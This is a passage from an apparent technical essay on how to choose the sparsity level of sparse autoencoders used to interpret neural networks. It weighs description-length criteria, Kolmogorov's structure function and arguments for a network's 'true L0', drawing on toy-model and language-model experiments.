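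Still and Bialek say they want the largest number of clusters that the data can resolve. This equals the true number only if there is one and the sample is big enough. They also tested points scattered around a ring, which have no natural clusters. The number of clusters the data supported grew roughly as the sample size to the power of 2/3, then levelled off at about 25. That was half the number of bins they had used for the variable they were clustering, so the binning set the limit. If a network's features are more like points on a ring than like five separate bell curves, the same method applied to an SAE would still return a number, which we might mistake for the number of features.

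A more basic obstacle to applying the method to SAEs is that it doesn't work with squared error. When Still and Bialek made the corresponding correction to the ordinary rate–distortion curve, the corrected curve had no peak. To get a peak for an SAE, we would have to choose what the latents should be informative about, such as the next token or the network's output, and the answer would depend on that choice.

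Data are also much less scarce for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, and anyone with the network can produce more by running it on more text. The limit would mainly affect very rare latents. A latent active on one token in 100 million would appear only about five times in 500 million tokens, too few to tell a rare feature from a coincidence. The method limits how fine a description can be, but it doesn't rule out coarser ones. Still and Bialek note that one can always use fewer clusters and keep less information, as Jones chooses to do with frame E.

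Buhmann (2010), in *Information theoretic model validation for clustering*, proposes a related criterion, that a clustering found in one data set should carry over to another, equally probable one. The criterion balances informativeness against robustness, since finer clusterings are more informative but less robust to measurement noise. For SAEs, this could mean training at each setting on two separate samples of text and measuring how much the latents found in both reveal about the activations. Latents would probably be more robust at low k, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds as k rose, but more informative at high k, so the best value could lie in between. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap rose with longer training, so the best k might increase with the amount of training.

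## Can the shortest description choose the setting?

The axes of the sparsity–reconstruction frontier have different units, so the curve doesn't show how much squared error one more active latent is worth. The minimum description length (MDL) principle avoids this problem by counting everything in bits and favoring the model with the smallest total. Some researchers applying MDL to sparse codes fix an acceptable error and look for the shortest description that achieves it. Others also count the bits needed to encode the error, so they don't have to choose an acceptable level in advance.

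### Fixing the error

Ayonrinde and colleagues fix the error at some tolerance ε. Among all SAEs with a loss below ε, the best is the one with the shortest description, which they call the MDL-SAE. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose ε. It can limit the squared error, or the network's loss at predicting text when the reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs with various widths and sparsity levels that meet the tolerance.
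3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. For each latent, count how often each rounded value occurs, including zero, and compute the entropy of those frequencies. The sum over all latents is the description length per input.
5. Select the SAE with the shortest description.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using BatchTopK SAEs with a squared error of about 0.0150. Rounding each active coefficient to about 5 bits changed the error by only 0.0001, roughly as much as the error varied between SAEs.

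Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because they needed many coefficients per image, and their latents looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because it takes many bits to say which of so many latents are active. Their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

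This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to break up a digit and the procedure didn't use any human ratings. But it covers one simple dataset at one tolerance. A looser tolerance might favour different latents, and if it were loose enough, the sender could transmit nothing and let the receiver guess the average image.

SAEs for language models may not have a best width in the middle of the range. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that a GPT-4 SAE with 16.8 million latents and k = 32 leaves less error than one with 131,000 latents and k = 64. At 7 bits per coefficient, describing an input takes at most 992 bits with the wider SAE and 1,536 with the narrower one. The wider SAE is better on both measures if we leave out its dictionary, which is 128 times as large. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary as negligible for large datasets because its size doesn't grow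 with the number of inputs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't be used to pick an L0 for a given width, because it needs SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. They are right, since at a fixed width the error falls as L0 rises, so only one L0 gives a particular error. If any error below ε is acceptable, the shortest description will usually come from the sparsest SAE that meets the tolerance. Either way, the choice of ε determines L0. The method can help us choose between a narrow, dense SAE and a wide, sparse one with the same error, but it can't help us decide how much error to accept.

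### When the sparser description is longer

Ayonrinde and colleagues also show that L0 and description length can disagree when the reconstruction error is identical. Suppose features A and B can each be present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each feature and uses both when the features occur together. Another has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", and never uses more than one at a time. Both SAEs reconstruct equally well, but the one with three latents has a lower L0, just as a single "blue square" latent is sparser than separate "blue" and "square" latents.

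Saying whether a latent is active takes H(p) bits on average, where p is how often it is active and H is the entropy function used for Dennett's frames. If A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, the totals are:

| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
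| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When the features are independent, two latents give a slightly shorter description than three, despite their higher L0. When the features usually occur together, adding a third latent for the combination shortens the description. The third latent becomes worthwhile when the features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs. Minimising L0 would favour three latents in every case, so description length is a better guide to when splitting is worthwhile.

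However, the result depends on encoding each latent separately. A sender could shorten the message by using the fact that the three latents are never active together, or that A and B tend to occur together. With the best possible code, both dictionaries take 0.94 bits in the independent case and 0.68 bits in the other, because they carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately because they want people to be able to understand each one without keeping track of the others, a requirement they call independent additivity. This is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it concerns the people who read the explanation rather than the network.

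They make a similar point about hierarchies. Every bird is an animal, so a sender could first say whether "animal" is active and mention "bird" only if it is. Suppose animals appear on 10% of inputs and birds on 5%. This hierarchical code takes 0.569 bits, compared with 0.573 for separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" that are never active together. The hierarchical code is shorter even though its L0 is higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.10.

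But if the sender encodes "animal" and "bird" separately, they take 0.755 bits, and using the "other animal" latent takes far fewer. That latent is a case of absorption, because it is general but fails to activate on birds. Minimising description length therefore encourages absorption under this simpler code, and discourages it only if the code allows for the hierarchy.

### Sending the error too

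If the sender also transmits the error, every SAE gives an exact description of the data, and we can compare their lengths directly. Sabeti, Song and Hero (2021), in *Data Discovery Using Lossless Compression-Based Sparse Representation*, did this with wavelets, a fixed set of short waves at right angles to one another. They note that without some further constraint no value of k is uniquely best. Requiring an exact description supplies one. For l measurements, the best k minimises

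(5/2)k + (k/2) log₂ l + l H(k/l) + (l/2) log₂(squared error)

The first two terms are the bits for the k coefficients, the third is the bits for identifying their wavelets, and the last is the bits for the error, apart from a constant. As k rises, the first three terms grow and the last one shrinks.

Sabeti and colleagues applied the formula to skin temperatures recorded before and after people were exposed to a cold virus. In two people who became infected, the best k varied about 1.7 times as much after exposure as before. In two who did not, the ratios were 0.93 and 1.17. Four people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests the best k can reflect something real about the data.

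The same reasoning gives a stopping rule for the GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. One more active latent costs about 21.6 bits. If the error is Gaussian and spread evenly over 768 dimensions, reducing it saves

(768/2) × log₂(old error / new error)

bits. This exceeds 21.6 only if the new error is less than about 96.2% of the old one. An extra latent is therefore worth sending only if it removes at least 3.8% of the squared error that remains. A fixed λ has to change when the activations are measured in different units, but this percentage doesn't.

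The SAE's 65 latents reduce the unexplained variance to 7%, so each latent cuts the remaining variance by 4.0% on average, barely above the break-even point. The strongest latents presumably cut much more than that and the weakest much less, so this SAE probably uses more latents than the rule would select.

The table below shows how one L0 can give the shortest description. Only the error in the row for 65 is measured, and the others are invented. The last column gives the total if the sender doesn't encode the order in which the latents appear.

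| L0 | Unexplained variance | Bits for latents | Bits for error | Total | Total without order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 173 | 4,745 | 4,918 | 4,902 |
| 16 | 20% | 346 | 4,484 | 4,830 | 4,786 |
| 32 | 12% | 692 | 4,201 | 4,893 | 4,775 |
| 65 | 7% | 1,405 | 3,903 | 5,308 | 5,006 |
| 128 | 4.5% | 2,766 | 3,658 | 6,424 | 5,708 |

The total description is shortest at an L0 of 16 if it includes bits for the order of the active latents, and at an L0 of 32 if it doesn't. At an L0 of 128, the description is longer than the raw activation's 5,376 bits either way.

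*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed tolerance with a code for the error. The sender transmits the latents and then only as much of the error as the receiver needs to get within the tolerance. This brings SAEs with different reconstruction errors to the same error, which answers Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's objection. If we apply this method to the table with a 10% tolerance, the totals for 8, 16, 32 and 65 latents are 817, 730, 793 and 1,405 bits. The best L0 is again 16, and it remains 16 for any tighter tolerance, because tightening the tolerance adds the same number of bits to every SAE that hasn't yet met it. Loosening it to 25% makes 8 the best. The tolerance therefore affects the choice only when it is looser than the error at which an exact description would stop adding latents.

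### What the answer depends on

Counting the error removes the need to choose a tolerance but requires other choices. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) designed a code for images that covers the error, the coefficients and the dictionary. They call the method parameter-free because the user has nothing to tune, but they still had to choose a form for each probability distribution, a rounding step for each part, and a few constants, some of which they argue have little effect.

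An exact description of real numbers needs a rounding step. Ramírez and Sapiro could round the error to whole brightness levels because their images came that way. Activations are floating-point numbers whose last digits probably don't matter, so somebody has to decide which digits to keep. That choice also limits how small an error is worth describing, because an error much smaller than the rounding step takes almost no bits to send. If the steps are spread over eight standard deviations, the limit is at about 99% explained variance with 4-bit rounding and about 99.98% with 7-bit rounding. Sabeti and colleagues' formula has no such limit. As k approaches l, the error approaches zero and the computed length goes to negative infinity, so they restrict k to less than half of l.

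The precision of the coefficients also matters. An extra GPT-2 latent has to remove 3.5% of the remaining error to offset the bits it adds to the description if each coefficient takes 5 bits, and 5.4% if each takes 16.

The 3.8% figure assumes a Gaussian error. Ramírez and Sapiro argue that the error in sparse coding contains systematic misfit as well as measurement noise, and they model the misfit with a Laplacian distribution, in which large errors are more common. As an extreme example, suppose 767 entries of an activation's error are 1 or −1 and one entry is 10. A latent that corrects only the large entry saves 68 bits under a Gaussian code but 14 under a Laplacian one. Using the latent takes 21.6 bits, so it shortens the description only under the Gaussian code.

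There is a further problem with the noise itself. Fel and colleagues derive a sparsity penalty from a model in which activations contain Gaussian noise with variance σ². In the one-dimensional case, each latent is active with probability π, and its coefficient is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length V. The most probable description then minimises half the squared error plus λ for each active latent, where

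λ = σ² ln(V(1 − π)/π)

This would determine λ if we knew σ², π and V. Ramírez and Sapiro can estimate σ² from an image because it measures the noise the camera added. But a network's activation has no measurement noise, so σ² has to represent whatever we have decided not to describe. The GPT-2 calculation avoids choosing σ² by treating everything the SAE fails to reconstruct as noise, though some of that error has structure.

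*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets a penalised loss as code lengths for the error, the coefficients and the dictionary's directions. This explains what the penalties could mean in bits, but the trainer still has to choose the weight on the coefficients.

In the table, coding the latents without their order doubled the best L0. At an L0 of 65, it lowers the break-even point from 3.8% to 2.8%. A code that also used how common some latents are, or which ones tend to occur together, could describe them in even fewer bits. A better code for the error would instead favor a lower L0, because reducing the error would save fewer bits.

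The shortest description depends on the amount of data. The GPT-2 SAE's dictionary takes 134 million bits, which is 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens but 1,344 bits per token over 100,000, far more than the SAE saves. Ramírez and Sapiro also shrink the dictionary's rounding step in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so each number takes about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. More data therefore justifies a more precise dictionary and usually a wider one. Researchers can always run the network on more text, so the sample size is largely their choice.

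A latent that adds more bits than it saves doesn't help compress the data, but the exact L0 at which this happens depends largely on the coding convention. In the table, the totals for 8, 16 and 32 latents differ by less than 2% when the order counts, so a small change in the code can easily change which setting has the shortest description.

Description length is more convincing when it gives the same answer under many conventions. Fel and colleagues used it to test whether the vision model DINOv3 represents concepts with single directions, as an SAE assumes, or with small blocks of directions that become active together. They trained 96 configurations of each of three designs. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every reported width and sparsity level, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. The results were similar at tolerances of 10% and 20%.

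Much of the saving comes from having fewer items to specify. Picking 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while picking 48 separate directions out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. The shorter description is good evidence about which kind of dictionary suits DINOv3, but it doesn't single out a sparsity level.

### Kolmogorov's ideal version

In 1974, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise without choosing a probability model. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out the consequences of this proposal in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

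In this approach, a model of some data x is a finite set S that contains x. Describing the set takes K(S) bits, and then saying which member of it is x takes log₂|S| bits. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest second part possible when the first part may use at most α bits:

h(α) = the lowest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

Dennett's frame B is a bar code pattern with 10% noise, meaning 90 of its 900 dots are wrong. The set of all 900-dot frames takes almost no bits to describe, but picking out one frame from it takes 900 bits. The set of frames that differ from bar code in exactly 90 dots might take 40 bits to describe, and picking out frame B then takes about 418 more. Picking out frame B from a set that contains only it takes no bits, but describing that set takes as many bits as describing the frame itself, which is about 458 if the wrong dots are random.

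The first 40 bits of model therefore save 482 bits, and after that each extra bit saves only one. The 40-bit model is the minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest model for which the two parts of the description together are as short as the shortest program for the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi regard the bits in this model as the meaningful information in the data and the remaining 418 as noise. The extra bits in any more complex model just copy noise. They compare this division to records of the planets' movements, where the laws of gravity are the meaningful part and the particular observational settings are accidental.

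*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* treats α, the limit on the model's complexity, as the counterpart of the rate in Shannon's theory. But the structure function measures both axes in bits, so we don't need to choose a weight λ to trade one against the other. An extra bit of model is worth adding when it saves more than one bit in describing the data given the model.

This identifies a best stopping point, but simpler models can still be useful. In the earlier example, Jones's description of frame E takes 863 bits, 40 of them for his model, and Brown's takes 598. If Brown's errors are random and no shorter description exists, his model is the minimal sufficient statistic. The extra 265 bits in Jones's description measure the structure his model misses. Even so, his model may be the best available at 40 bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, at each level of complexity, the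 model that gives the shortest description also fits the data best, to within a small margin.

They also prove that a structure function can have almost any shape, so it may drop steeply several times before only noise remains. Each earlier drop marks real but partial structure, as Jones's bar code does. A flat stretch after a steep drop doesn't show that no structure remains, because another drop may come later.

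The best model also needn't match the process that produced the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine 100,000 tosses of a fair coin that all happen to come up 0. "A fair coin" is the true source, but it is a bad model of that result. If a pattern's realness depends on how well it describes the data, this counts against Fodor's view that a pattern is real only if it existed cleanly in whatever produced the data.

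No program can compute the structure function for all data, just as none can compute the length of the shortest description. We can approach that length from above by running every possible program in parallel and keeping the shortest description found so far. But no procedure can steadily approach the measure of how well the best model fits, either from above or from below. We therefore can't prove that an SAE's leftover error is pure noise.

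Comparing SAEs with this ideal also shows how they differ from Jones's and Brown's models. Jones's model is simpler than Brown's, so each can be the best at its own level of complexity. In an SAE, the dictionary corresponds to the model, while the active latents and the error belong to the second part. Two SAEs of equal width have dictionaries of about the same length whatever their L0, so they are at the same level of complexity. If their totals differ, only one of them can be the best at that level, though both can still pass Dennett's bit-map test.

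The ideal standard may not favour any SAE. A receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can recompute the activations from the text alone, which takes about 16 billion bits for a billion tokens. Sending GPT-2's 124 million weights adds only about 2 billion bits. An exact description based on the SAE takes at least 5 trillion bits. By Kolmogorov's standard, the structure in GPT-2's activations is mostly GPT-2 plus any regularities in the text, and an SAE corresponds at best to one of the earlier drops.

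## Does the network have a correct sparsity of its own?

The shortest description depends partly on coding conventions that people choose, so it can't show that a network has one correct sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the answer in the network instead. They don't set their argument out in premises, but it comes to this:

1. An activation is a sum of directions, one for each feature present.
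2. Each feature is either present or absent, so a definite number of them are active on average. This number is the true L0.
3. An SAE learns the network's features only if its own L0 is close to the true L0.
4. So one sparsity setting is correct for that network, and SAEs trained far from it learn the wrong features.

Researchers can test the claim about what an SAE learns by using artificial data, where they know the features. It is much harder to find out whether real activations are sums of discrete features at all.

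### Artificial data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built activations from 50 orthogonal features in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 11 features were active at once. Some tended to occur together and others tended not to. BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the 50 features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

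They then made an SAE by hand whose latents were the 50 true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. So anyone choosing between the two by error would reject the correct dictionary.

Error is also a poor guide when L0 is too high. Bal trained TopK SAEs on a tiny network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

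| k | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Each feature was present on 5% of inputs, so only about 1.1 of the 22 were active on average. The SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22 features at nearly four times the true L0. Bal didn't try a lower k, and the network is very small, but the result suggests that an SAE's L0 doesn't always have to be very close to the true L0.

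Having the right L0 doesn't guarantee that an SAE learns the correct features. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs had the right L0 but missed nearly every feature in one artificial dataset. The result can also depend on how L0 changes during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE learned the correct features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

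### Why mixing lowers the error

When only one latent could be active, the best "country" latent tilted towards "North America". A slight tilt can reduce the average error even when two features seldom occur together. Suppose features A and B each have strength 1. Tilting A's latent about 6 degrees towards B cuts the error on inputs with both features from 1 to 0.80, and adds only 0.01 to the error on inputs with A alone. This tilt lowers the average error if inputs with both features are more than a twentieth as common as inputs with A alone. If they are rarer, a smaller tilt still lowers it.

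Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this more generally. The gain from a small tilt is proportional to the tilt, while the harm is proportional to its square, so some tilt always helps if the SAE ever has to leave out a feature that is present. Training will therefore move the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. They confirmed this with five features and a true L0 of 2. An SAE that began with the correct latents and an L0 of 1.8 ended up with mixed latents.

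In that experiment, one feature was correlated with the other four, and the latent for each of those four also included some of the first feature. The amount was negative when the correlation was negative. The paper suggests that a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, which is hard to make sense of. The latents did not mix features that were uncorrelated.

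The proof doesn't quite match these results. It predicts that A's latent will tilt towards B whenever the two occur together and B is left out, correlated or not, and it never predicts a negative tilt. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that negative correlation reverses the direction, but in their formula the gain depends on the product of two strengths, and both are positive.) The mismatch probably arises because the proof leaves out the SAE's constant offset, which a trained SAE can use to supply the average amount of whatever its latents omit. A's latent then needs to add some B only if B is more common than usual when A is present, and to subtract some if B is less common.

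In one of their worked examples, A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and B never occurs alone. Pure latents leave an average error of 0.4, and tilting A's latent while keeping B's fixed reduces it to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for A and another for A and B together would leave no error. That dictionary has no obvious flaw, and we can call it mixed only because we know the example was built from A and B.

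### Treating polysemanticity as a third quantity

Mencattini and colleagues add polysemanticity to rate and distortion. For each latent, they take its highest cosine similarity with any true concept, square it, and subtract the result from 1. A latent that matches a concept scores 0, and one halfway between two concepts scores 0.5. A dictionary's polysemanticity P is the average over its latents. They then define the rate–distortion–polysemanticity function:

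R\*(D₀, P₀) = the lowest L0 among SAEs with error at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀

They prove that tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never lower the L0 needed for a given error. This follows directly from the definition, since a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the same would be true of any other property we might put in place of polysemanticity. It also allows the price of monosemanticity to be zero. To say more about the price, they assume that concepts are at right angles, that each is either absent or present with strength 1, and that the SAE has no offset. For monosemantic SAEs that report only concepts actually present, they then get a simple law:

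error + L0 = average number of active concepts

Each active latent removes one unit of squared error. If 11 concepts are active on average, a monosemantic SAE with an L0 of 5 must have an error of 6.

Under this law, adding a latent that represents a concept always lowers the loss by 1 and adds λ to it, so for every λ below 1 a monosemantic SAE represents all the concepts it can, and its L0 stays the same across a wide range of λ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something similar in their toy model, where the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed near 11 while they varied the penalty widely. Such a plateau would favour one sparsity level over its neighbours, but so far it has appeared only in data made from discrete features.

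A monosemantic SAE can leave out concepts but can't blend them, so only certain combinations of error and L0 are possible, and its frontier is a staircase. Suppose three concepts occur on 50%, 30% and 20% of inputs, and the SAE represents each one either every time it occurs or never. Leaving out the rarest gives an error of 0.2 and an L0 of 0.8. Leaving out the 30% concept instead gives an error of 0.3 and an L0 of 0.7. If we allow an error of 0.25, the SAE still needs an L0 of 0.8, because there is no option between these two.

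Blending concepts in one latent can give lower error than these SAEs when the concepts occur together often enough. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents, and the best monosemantic SAE represents B and C and omits A. If the SAE may use both latents at once, replacing the B latent with one for A and B together lowers the error whenever B occurs with A more often than without it. For example, this happens if A is present on 60% of inputs and B and C are each present on 70%, all independently. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence, not correlation, causes mixing. But their SAEs have no offset, and an offset works best for features present on most inputs. This may be why they disagree with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

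One experiment tested the tradeoff with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions and an average of about 0.6 concepts active per input. Penalising mixed latents raised the error at a given k. The smallest k tested was 1, which is above the 0.6 average, so mixing can reduce error even when L0 isn't too low on average.

### Looking for the true L0 in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a measure that doesn't require one. They average the absolute cosine similarity between the directions of every pair of latents. If two latents have each absorbed a share of the same third feature, they point in more similar directions than pure latents would. With shares of 0.3 each, the similarity is about 0.09, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in Gemma 2 2B. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

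This depends on the true features having unrelated directions. If a network gave "dog" and "wolf" similar directions, a correct dictionary would score worse than one that artificially separated them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens and three seeds at each L0. On layer 7 of Llama, the measure had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0 but almost flat over a long range above that. In both cases, it rose as L0 fell below around 200, and the SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 probing tasks. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

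They recommend using the measure to rule out settings that are clearly wrong, especially low ones, and combining it with other tests, because some of its minima are broad. On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs, so the result depends somewhat on the SAE's design.

Another result from layer 12 is harder to reconcile with a single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto the latents' directions, expecting mixed latents to give a wide spread around zero. The spread was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate hump of large values appeared. They suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, a range of settings is reasonable, each better for some latents than for others.

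The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. For an SAE with only 25 latents, trained on the 50-feature toy model, the best L0 was 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that L0, the latents were somewhat mixed. A realist can accept this, since 11 features are still active in the data on average and 7.6 is the share that a small dictionary can hold. But then an elbow near 200 for SAEs with 32,768 latents doesn't show that Gemma has 200 features active per token. The elbow should move up as the SAE gets wider, and it should level off only if the number of features is limited and the SAE can hold nearly all of them. It's also a little suspicious that SAEs of the same width have elbows in about the same place for two different models, at different layers. Repeating the experiment at several widths would show how much of the 200 comes from the network.

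The agreement with probing is some support, but probing may not measure polysemanticity well. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine common measures on public SAEs for Gemma. They compared pairs of SAEs where one had lower L0 and lower error than the other, or was lower on one and equal on the other, and expected a good measure to rate that SAE as more polysemantic. For TopK SAEs, sparse probing was the best of the nine, but it still reversed the expected order in 35% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. Automated interpretability scores reversed it in 89%. For ReLU SAEs, sparse probing reversed it in 71%.

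However, this test is stricter than their theorem justifies. The theorem compares the best possible SAEs within each limit, so it need not hold for two particular SAEs, one of which may just be a worse SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with random directions had the same L0 as their trained one but a higher error. By this test, a good measure should rate the random SAE as at least as monosemantic as the trained one, which is absurd. So the failures are weaker evidence against the measures than Mencattini and colleagues suggest.

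### The assumption Fodor would have made

In both the toy models and Dennett's bar-code frames, a program starts from the kind of clean pattern that Fodor demanded. A follower of Dennett can therefore accept all the toy results and deny that they are any evidence about a network whose activations weren't generated from such a pattern.

The follower of Dennett could also point out that, at an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary describes the data better than the "correct" one, which has almost twice the error. If patterns are real because they help us describe data efficiently, this would be a reason to prefer the mixed dictionary.

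The realist has a good reply if we count all the bits. At 7 bits per coefficient, plus about 5.6 to say which of the 50 latents is active, 11 true features take about 139 bits and describe the activation exactly. Five take 63. If the hand-made SAE stops at five, the sender can use the other 76 bits to add the remaining six or so features from the same dictionary, which removes the error. The mixed SAE leaves a smaller squared error, but no such short list describes it. That error may be spread over all 50 directions, and 76 bits would allow only about 1.5 bits for each, far too few at this level of rounding. Total description length therefore favours the true dictionary, and in data like these, minimising it gives the L0 the realist would choose, which is 11.

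The agreement depends on the data being an exact sum of a few features. No SAE for a language model has come near zero reconstruction error at a low L0, so we don't know that a short list of features can fully describe the model's activations.

Whether a latent mixes concepts also depends on what counts as one concept. Zhang and Wang define a monosemantic latent as one that matches a single concept from a set fixed at a stated level of detail. The program that generates an artificial dataset fixes this set, but for a language model somebody has to decide first whether "Canadian city" is one concept or two. Zhang and Wang want sparsity because people need to understand the explanations. Even if each latent matched exactly one concept, nobody could follow an explanation with a thousand terms. If that is why SAEs should be sparse, the right L0 depends on the reader, and the network's own number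 of active features could be far too high to be useful.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the realist the best answer so far in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They take as a hypothesis that discrete features exist and ask what would follow.

Suppose that a dictionary of M directions reproduces every activation exactly, using at most K at a time. Suppose also that different sparse combinations of directions never produce nearly the same activation, which rules out Gao and colleagues' SAE with a latent for every activation, and that any K features can occur together in enough different proportions. Peng and colleagues prove that any other exact dictionary meeting the same separation requirement must sometimes use at least K directions at a time. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must sometimes use at least 2K at a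 time, and any with the same M and K must be the same dictionary. Different exact dictionaries that are at least as large and no sparser may also exist.

The condition about proportions prevents a single "blue square" latent from replacing "blue" and "square". Concepts that are always either fully present or fully absent, as in Mencattini and colleagues' model, don't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out merging them.

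This constrains Dennett's indeterminacy, because if the hypothesis holds, two equally economical exact descriptions can't divide up the activations differently. But Jones and Brown both accept some error, and practical SAEs have errors too. For approximate dictionaries, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result. An SAE smaller than M should recover the most common features if its error is close to the lowest possible, and wider SAEs should recover more of them. The theorem assumes that the SAE has the same K as the true dictionary, though their simulations suggest some flexibility, and it doesn't provide a way to find that K.

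The theory also makes predictions that could have failed. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Some general latents also disappeared as the SAE grew and came back at still larger widths, which we wouldn't expect if features simply split into ever finer pieces.

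These results make it less plausible that the features are artifacts of individual SAEs, but they don't establish that the features are discrete parts of the network. Common patterns in text could also produce latents that persist across widths and datasets, and SAEs find interpretable latents even in networks with random weights. The predictions concern width and training data, so they leave open whether the same latents persist when only the sparsity changes.

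### Are real features discrete directions?

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction and the weak claim that some are.

The weak claim has a lot of support. The survey lists studies that found directions for many features, including sentiment, grammatical gender, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. Some of the evidence is causal. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge. But the true-L0 argument works only if an activation consists entirely or almost entirely of such directions. Otherwise, counting them won't give the right sparsity.

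Lee and colleagues also describe several counterexamples to the strong claim. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and they arrange the numbers they use in addition along a spiral. Researchers found directions for relations that are common in text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for current types of language model, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

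This matters for L0. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. An SAE could have seven latents, one for each day, with exactly one active at a time. It could also have four, pointing east, west, north and south. If Monday lies due east, it activates only the east latent and every other day activates two, so the average L0 is about 1.9. Both dictionaries describe the days exactly. Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine whether one or two features are active on Tuesday, because the two coordinates occur in only seven combinations. A realist could answer that the circle is a single two-dimensional feature. That seems reasonable, but then the number of active features is no longer the number of latents an SAE should use.

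How researchers define a feature can also affect whether they find a direction for it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the classifiers instead predicted whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. This supports the realist, because the network had a definite way of representing the board and the researchers' first guess about it was wrong. It also shows that failing to find a direction for a concept is weak evidence that the network has no discrete features.

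Even if every feature had its own direction, a token might have no definite number of active features. Suppose the features on some token have strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With a cut-off of 0.1, 10 features count as active, and with a cut-off of 0.01, 100 do. The toy models avoid this problem because their programs switch each feature on or off before setting its strength.

Activations could also vary in many directions at once without containing any sparse features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which reasoning activations have one stable component plus random variation spread evenly over many other directions. All of those other directions are active on every input, and rotating them gives an equally good description, so no small L0 is correct for that part of the activation. The paper argues that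 a sparse SAE will suppress this variation and keep the stable component. This is a mathematical model, not a measurement. An SAE trained on such activations would still have an L0 and a set of latents, and the latent for the stable component might look interpretable.

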